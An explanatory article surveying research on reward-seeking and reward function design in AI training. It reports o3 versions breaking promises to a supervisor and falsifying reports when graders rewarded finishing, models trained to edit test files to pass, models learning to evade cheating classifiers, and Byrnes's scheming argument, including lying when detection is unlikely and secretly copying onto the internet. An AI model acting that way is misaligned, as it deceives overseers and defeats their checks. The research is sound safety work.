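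The experiment needed two conflicting preferences because a simpler version, with documents describing only one party's preferences, had failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Its behaviour therefore didn't show which party it was trying to please.

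### Later versions follow the grader more

The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from successive stages of one training run without safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early to the late versions. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

Later versions might have learned the documents better, which could strengthen an existing lean towards the grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examines this and several other explanations and finds that none accounts for the rise. However, the rise was clear on only two of the four main coding tests, and results on the other two were mixed.

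In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed this. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
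|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken promises at nearly the same rate before it saw the documents, so the documents did not teach it this behavior. It became honest when the documents stated that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also stated that the leadership preferred a finished task. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports.

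Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with a faulty reward. These models had learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. For one style of code, the average grader gap was 86 points in the retrained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 33 in the original. It was 15 points in the retrained Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. A faulty reward may therefore change what a model pursues on other tasks.

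To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party on short programming tasks, but on the three other tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, because it had learned its preference less thoroughly than the other two.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. Training on the invented documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, posted on LessWrong on December 4, 2026, vigji reported that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training.

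Perhaps Olmo's training did not encourage reward-seeking, or perhaps the documents did not work on it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result in a new model is hard to interpret. Other models show signs of grader awareness, although a model can be aware of its grader without trying to please it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

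A model that learns to seek reward has learned the wrong goal, but scoring it with its original reward function would not reveal this, because the model scores well wherever there is a grader whose preferences it can guess. It may fail when there is no grader, or when the grader rewards something the model's developers don't want.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Recent work on selection during training suggests that more varied training could encourage reward-seeking, even if moving 2% of the coins can protect the intended goal.

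*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. Its simplest form is:

`change in the trait's average = covariance of trait and reward / average reward`

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose a model takes into account what the grader wants in half of its answers. Of these, 60% earn a point, compared with 40% of the rest. The covariance between this trait and reward is then 0.05. Dividing it by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.1, so the share of answers with the trait should rise from 50% to 60%. This assumes that training copies answers in proportion to their reward, whereas real training adjusts the network that produces them.

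In the paper's simulation, a trait that the reward function ignored still spread when it tended to appear in rewarded answers, and declined when it tended to appear in unrewarded ones. Running right spread the same way among CoinRun agents, because it led to coins. But a trait can't spread if no answer displays it, no matter how well it would be rewarded.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

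A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model has a million training attempts. At the start, it uses a suitable specialised skill in one attempt in ten, and tries to work out what the grader wants in only one in 10,000. Both strategies earn the same reward when the model uses them.

| Kinds of task | Attempts at each kind | Uses of each specialised skill | Uses of reward-seeking |
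|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

With ten kinds of task, the model practises each specialised skill a hundred times as much as reward-seeking. With 10,000 kinds, it practises reward-seeking ten times as much as any one skill, because it can seek reward on every kind of task. Training would then change these rates, probably increasing the advantage of whichever strategy was ahead.

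*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a more detailed toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. Using another toy model, the research group Geodesic found that the strategies an AI happens to try first can strongly affect what it learns. The same varied training might therefore produce different results depending on how the AI behaved beforehand.

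The same argument applies to any widely useful strategy, including ones developers want, such as reading instructions carefully. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting reward on the current task is only one of several motives training might favour. So variety may produce a general strategy other than reward-seeking.

The o3 results do not test the prediction, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later versions from one run rather than models with narrower and more varied training. Researchers could test it by giving copies of one model the same amount of training on ten, 1,000 or 10,000 kinds of task, then measuring the grader gap in each copy. If the prediction is right, the gap should grow with the number of kinds.

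### When variety protects the intended goal

These predictions are compatible with the CoinRun results, because variety in training can remove a wrong goal only by making it earn less reward. When the researchers moved some coins, agents that always ran right missed them and earned less. But a reward-seeking model loses no reward in a new environment if it correctly guesses what the grader rewards there. Højmark and colleagues make the same argument, and add that training against bad behaviour may only teach such a model more about its grader.

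Variety should therefore work best when it separates the intended goal from the likely wrong ones, and when the system can't pursue the reward itself. CoinRun met both conditions. The agent could learn to run right or to reach the coin, but it had no concept of a grader. Most animals are similar. A finch that builds with many kinds of string can learn more about string, but presumably can't reason about how its brain produces reward.

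Varied training should still correct narrow mistakes in a capable language model, like always running right. It may also encourage reward-seeking if predicting the grader is easier to learn than the intended behaviour. Developers could make the intended behaviour easier to learn by rewarding it directly in many settings.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, rewarding traits that included truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. On over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks, the models did better than a baseline with the same computing power. OpenAI reports that the gains extended beyond the areas used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

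This is encouraging evidence that varied training can help good behaviour carry over to new situations. But the benchmarks have graders too, so a model that had learned to please graders could also have done well on them. Repeating Højmark's honesty test on these models would help show whether they had learned to value honesty itself. If so, they should keep their promises even after reading that the grader rewards breaking them.

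## Reward functions designed to hold up on new inputs

Moving a few coins corrected the CoinRun agents, but only because the researchers knew what to move. Some researchers therefore try to design rewards that still work in situations they didn't anticipate. Several of their ideas have counterparts in animals, such as a rat's wariness of new flavours and its loss of interest in salt once it has had enough.

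### A reward as evidence of what the designer wants

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects the robot to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function for those. The robot then comes to a field of lava. Her reward function doesn't reliably penalise lava, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

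The researchers' solution is for the robot to treat the reward function as a clue to what Alice wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. In slightly simplified notation:

`P(r | r*, M) ∝ exp(β · 𝔼[r*(h)])`

`P(r* | r, M) ∝ P(r | r*, M) · P(r*)`

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `M` | The environment Alice had in mind |
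| `r` | The reward function she wrote |
| `r*` | A reward function she may really have wanted |
| `h` | What the robot does in `M` when it follows `r` |
| `β` | How good Alice is at designing rewards |
| `P(r*)` | How likely `r*` seemed before the robot saw `r` |
| `∝` | "Is proportional to" |

The first line means that Alice is more likely to write a reward if the resulting behaviour would give her what she really wants. The second uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward she wanted from the one she wrote. Because Alice's environment had no lava, a penalty for lava would have changed nothing the robot did there. She was therefore equally likely to write the reward she did whether or not she wanted lava penalised, and the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

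Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. If the robot assigns equal probability to each square of lava being worth −10, 0 or +10 points, the average is zero, so a robot that planned for the average would drive in just like the literal one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst of the rewards it treated as possible, and it avoided the lava.

They tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed gave conflicting readings, with one identifying lava as the target and the other identifying it as grass. It went to a target that both sensors identified.

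In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 measurements of each square. It still avoided lava when its reward depended directly on the measurements. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the robot then had no way to tell that it should be cautious.

The main objection to the method is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and an experienced weaverbird that refuses raffia may be making the same mistake. They expected the robot to need to ask its designer about new things. That could work for a robot that rarely meets anything new, but almost every conversation with a language model is new in some way, so the model would also have to identify which differences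 matter.

The method also needs the right reward to be among those the robot considers. The 2017 version was limited to weighted sums of features, which may not include anything close to what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxed this to any set of possible rewards over which a computer can do the inference. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method uses each reward as evidence about a single underlying goal. The paper reports that this takes less effort and gives better results than writing one reward for all the environments.

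### Rewards that use what a model has learned

Alice's robot has no information that lava is dangerous, but a language model does, from the text it was trained on. A reward that draws on this information could cover cases its designers never listed, much as a learned predictor in Byrnes's theory lets an inborn fear of spiders extend to a spider that is out of sight.

Developers already use rewards of this kind. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. People label a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate their judgements, and its scores become the reward for training the first model. Developers can repeat the cycle to collect more labels and improve the reward model. They may also have a language model judge the answers against a written set of principles.

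Byrnes objects in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that an AI system able to fool a person can also fool a model trained on people's judgements. The model may be easier to fool, because trained classifiers often give strange results on unfamiliar inputs, and the AI system will learn to exploit those results during training. Developers could penalise unfamiliar answers, but Byrnes points out that this would also discourage new ideas, just as the cautious robot's avoidance of unfamiliar things keeps it from the pot of gold.

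Reward models score only a system's output. A reward could also depend on activity inside the system's network, which might reveal a lie that looks true from the output alone. In 2026, researchers found several kinds of internal activity that such a reward might use.

*The Value Axis* (2026) looks for activity that reflects whether a model is on the right track. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 300 conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a metaphor, and a user replies only with +1 or −1. The model discovers the rule between the second and sixth paragraph and gets every later paragraph right. The researchers subtracted a model's average activity before a change in its prospects from its average activity afterwards, which gave them a direction in the network that tracks how well things are going.

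*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looks for signs of reward hacking in a model's internal activity. The researchers trained one version of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then recorded the activity of both as they wrote. They compressed the recordings into a smaller set of features and trained a classifier on those features to estimate whether an answer involved reward hacking. Anthropic's work on emotion concepts, which Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta cite in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, gives evidence that activity associated with desperation helped cause cheating in a model that kept failing software tests.

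These studies find useful information inside a network, but they use it to study or monitor the model, not to reward it. Using this information as a reward could make it less reliable. Suppose a classifier penalises a model whenever it detects internal activity associated with cheating. Training could remove the penalty by stopping the cheating, or by changing the activity so that the classifier no longer recognises it. If cheating still earns points on the task, training would favour the second.

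*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) uses a model's own written assessment, rather than its internal activity, as a reward. Before each action, the model writes a short judgement of how the task is going. The researchers convert this into a number and add it to the task reward, with a weight between 0 and 1 that changes during training. They expect the model's judgements to become more accurate as it improves, which should improve its training further. But the model could also learn to praise itself. If praise adds up to half a point, a model that fails while praising itself gets a higher reward than one that accurately reports its failure.

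Researchers could test whether training against an internal classifier makes models honest or teaches them to hide cheating. They would build two classifiers by different methods, use only one as a reward, and include tasks where they could check for cheating directly. If the classifier used as a reward detected less cheating while the actual amount stayed the same, the model would have learned to evade it. The second classifier would show whether the signs of cheating had disappeared altogether or had only become undetectable to the first.

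### Rewards that level off

A reward with satiation stops growing once there is enough of something. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* proposes giving many of an AI system's goals a target range and the rest diminishing returns. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* argues that a system with such goals has little reason to take extreme measures for any one of them, and that people can redirect it by changing the targets.

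*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how well language models handle goals like these. It gave four simple tasks to two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each task ten times for 100 steps. At every step, the model read the current quantities and its reward, then chose how much to consume or harvest.

| Task | What the reward favoured | What the models did |
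|---|---|---|
| One quantity with a target | Staying near the target | Mostly succeeded |
| Two independent quantities with targets | Staying near both targets | Often let one rise far above its target |
| Two quantities with diminishing returns | A balance between them | Often increased only one |
| A renewable food supply | A steady harvest | Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and GPT-4o mini too little |

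The failures usually began after a period of good performance. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept two quantities close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then began consuming too much of one and finished 227 above the target. In another, it consumed a little more each time, reaching 325 units in a single step, and finished with one quantity 10,978 above its target and the other almost exactly on target.

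Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate the failures and do not give overall failure rates, so it's unclear how common the worst cases were. But the models did manage a target when there was only one. They may have started copying their own recent actions. That would explain why a model repeated a choice that no longer made sense, though it explains less well why the amounts kept growing.

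The researchers also suspect that training often adds up rewards for different goals so that balance is unnecessary. In one run with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested only one quantity from the eleventh step onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Under a simple sum, this is as good as 615 of each. If the reward is the sum of the logarithms, the balanced result scores 12.8 and the lopsided one 12.0. However, the reward in the test did favour balance, and telling the models to balance the two quantities reduced the failures without eliminating them.

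More capable models may do better. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) put groups of language-model agents in charge of a shared resource, such as a fishing lake. None of the models preserved the resource in every run of all three scenarios, but larger models generally lasted longer. In *Reproducibility Study of “Cooperate or Collapse”* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fish stock for all 12 simulated months. GPT-4o mini and several other models typically took more than 70% of the fish in the first month, and the stock collapsed within two months. GPT-4o mini does not seem to maximise its harvest in every situation, since it had harvested too little when it managed a food supply alone.

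These experiments tested whether models already trained in other ways would follow a satiating reward that was described to them. None of them trained a model with such a reward. The results therefore show that describing a target to a model is not always enough, but they do not show whether building satiation into its training would work.

A comment on Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* proposes a specific formula, which developers would apply to whatever reward `w` they already use:

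`u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)`

Here `α` sets how quickly the reward levels off. If `α` is 1, a reward of 1 becomes 0.63, a reward of 5 becomes 0.993, and no transformed reward can exceed 1. A system would therefore prefer a guaranteed reward of 1 to an even chance of 0 or 5, which averages 0.50 after the transformation. The commenter says this makes reward hacking trivial to prevent.

That seems too strong. The formula discourages risky schemes because it makes a huge reward hardly better than a moderate one. But a higher reward always counts as better, so a system that can safely cheat its way from 5 to 1,000 still gains 0.007. And if cheating is the easiest way to reach 5, the formula barely discourages it.

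Even a reward that stops completely at its target can give a system reason to keep acting. Suppose a system earns one point if a tank is full at the end of the day, and it is 99% sure that the tank will be. It can still raise its expected score by almost a hundredth of a point by guarding the tank, adding a spare pump or preventing anyone from switching the system off. A rat that has had enough salt loses interest and does something else. To get the same effect, designers would have to limit how much effort the system spends on making sure the tank is full, as well as the level it is rewarded for reaching.

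### When to stop adjusting a system's goals

Imprinting largely settles whom a chick will follow. Developers could similarly stop rewards from changing an AI system's goals after a certain point, or in certain situations. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses the term "sculpting" for how rewards shape a system's desires. He thinks too much and too little sculpting are both dangerous.

A system becomes over-sculpted when its desires fit the reward function so closely that they also fit the function's mistakes. If the reward includes people's approval, the system may come to favour threatening people until they approve. An under-sculpted system stopped learning too soon. Its desires depend on which experiences it happened to have first, and it has to apply half-formed concepts to situations where nobody has corrected it. A CoinRun agent that stopped learning before the coins moved would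 keep running past them.

Byrnes's example of useful under-sculpting is a person who avoids an addictive drug for fear of getting hooked. The drug would be rewarding, but the person's value function has not learned this from experience and still rates taking it as bad. Some people with an addiction take medicines such as naltrexone, in effect editing their own reward function to match what they want. This is good for the person, but developers would find it hard to correct an AI system that edited its reward function to suit its current desires.

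The simplest way to avoid over-sculpting is to stop all changes to a system's desires after a fixed time, which Byrnes considers too crude. He suggests that human compassion works more selectively, like the lasting fear of hidden spiders. In his theory, a person's learned model of others updates only when inborn detectors for faces, voices and touch indicate that someone is there. Someone who thinks about harming an absent friend therefore keeps feeling bad about it.

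To copy this, developers would need a reliable signal for when to allow learning. If the signal is a simple cue, the wrong thing may trigger it, as a puppet and a sheet do for a crane chick. If it is a complicated learned judgement, training may corrupt it like any other. Byrnes says he has no elegant way to balance the two dangers.

### Punishing lies or punishing detected lies

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on a system's outward behaviour or on the state of the world. Game scores are behaviorist, and so are the reward models used for language models, which score only the text. By contrast, a reward for curiosity depends partly on what the system has already learned. Byrnes believes people's social and moral drives also depend on their thoughts.

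He argues that behaviorist rewards will eventually lead sufficiently capable systems to scheme, that is, to act cooperative while looking for chances to do serious harm. Developers may intend to punish lying, but a reward that depends on behaviour can punish only detected lies. Suppose a successful lie earns one point, a detected lie loses five and honesty earns nothing. Lying then scores better than honesty on average whenever the chance of detection is below one in six, so a system that can estimate this chance will do best by lying only when it is low.

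Byrnes then argues that a capable system could increase almost any reward by secretly copying itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and computing power to help the original. His argument is mainly about future systems that learn and plan as human brains do, but he expects the same of language models if they come to get most of their ability from reinforcement learning.

Developers could set traps, in which a system seems to have an unwatched chance to break the rules. Byrnes agrees that they should, but only as a check. He compares the system to a prisoner who has been caught escaping several times. If a riot left the gates open and the guards gone, the prisoner would leave, because punishment taught him which attempts fail but didn't make him like prison.

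The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests that the reward function should become more capable as the system it trains does. Byrnes takes this to mean using AI assistants to catch misbehaviour. He accepts that they might keep a system from drifting far towards scheming, but they would still miss some cases and might scheme themselves.

A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that the assistants don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the system being trained can't systematically exploit their mistakes. The calculation above supports this up to a point. If a detected lie lost 50 points instead of five, lying would raise the expected reward only when the chance of detection was below about 2%. A system that couldn't reliably recognise such occasions would do better by never lying. But this applies only while the system is unsure whether it will be caught. Byrnes is asking what it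 would do if it knew that nobody could catch it, and rewards based on detection provide no direct training for that case.

The same commenter thought that parts of Byrnes's case justify saying that scheming might happen, not that such rewards are "doomed", which is a fairer conclusion. Byrnes shows that such a reward cannot distinguish an honest system from one that lies only when lying is safe, but he doesn't show which of the two training will produce. He dismisses the hope that training will favour honesty because it is the simpler rule, pointing out that game-playing systems easily learn exceptions, such as avoiding Pac-Man's ghosts except when they turn blue, but a system can only learn an exception it has encountered and benefited from.

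The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested fits the first half of his argument, because it usually broke its promise unless it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. But breaking a promise in order to finish a coding task is far from secretly gathering power. Redwood Research considers reward-seeking plausible because it is a simple goal that needs no elaborate plan. A system that pursues only a high score on its current task might cheat whenever it could and have no reason to copy itself onto the internet.

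Byrnes accepts that training on human feedback has not produced schemers. He thinks this is partly because such training is weak, since language models get most of their ability from predicting text. He worries more about training on tasks with checkable answers, which has already produced models that lie and cheat. His prediction will become easier to test as developers train more on such tasks.

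Rewards that depend on a system's thoughts are not automatically safer. Byrnes notes that a reward for curiosity makes a system harder to align. When another commenter asked whether his argument also applies to any imperfect reward based on thoughts, he agreed that it applies to at least some. A system punished for deceptive thoughts only when a classifier detects them may learn to have deceptive thoughts that the classifier misses.

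### A field of reward function design?

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes points out that the reward function is a tiny part of a program but has a huge influence on the result. If developers reversed the rewards for winning and losing in a system like AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, it would become superb at losing. Yet he estimates that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook will spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees a similar gap in neuroscience, where AI-minded researchers study how brains learn from rewards but rarely ask what the rewards are. He wants researchers to work out how people's inborn rewards produce compassion and respect for norms, and whether something similar would work for AI.

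This field arguably already exists. A commenter asked how the proposal differs from research on inferring people's goals from their behaviour, which is closely related to Alice's robot. Joar Skalse's *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* aims to give reward learning a mathematical foundation. Mainstream reinforcement learning researchers study the subject too. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* examines how experts choose rewards. The true measure of success often gives feedback too rarely for a system to learn from, so experts use a substitute that gives feedback more often and adjust it until it seems to work. The resulting reward may suit one learning method but not the task.

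Byrnes answered diplomatically in the comments that all this work belongs in the field, which also needs ideas nobody has had yet. He added, less diplomatically, that he doubts whether inferring people's goals helps with the dangers that worry him. As with Turner's trees, a reward cannot easily refer to people's goals if nobody knows which part of the system represents them. He also suspects that the most powerful learning methods will be incompatible with this approach, and he is not confident that a superintelligent system would be safe just because it wanted whatever a particular person wanted at the moment.

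His answers show that existing research includes methods for working out what designers want, but much less on which rewards would make a system care about that when nobody is checking. Commenters raised a similar point about language models. One argued that most alignment research examines the results of the few kinds of reward companies already use, and seldom tries others.

Another commenter doubted that even a clever reward could be enough, because a very capable system that maximises any single number hard enough may produce an extreme result that nobody wanted. On this view, the reward is only one part of the design, along with the data the system first learns from, the limits on what it can do and the tools for inspecting it.

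Another suggestion was to search for good rewards automatically by simulating groups of agents that have to cooperate. This resembles the search by Singh and colleagues, who tried thousands of reward functions and kept the best. Byrnes replied that a search is no help if every reward in the set leads to a dangerous system, so researchers first need a theory of which kinds of reward to include. He agreed that they would then have to find the right strength for each drive by trial and error, since the strength of drives varies between people and the extremes cause trouble. But a simulation always differs from the real world, and he warned that a system trained among other AI systems might learn to care about those systems and not about people.
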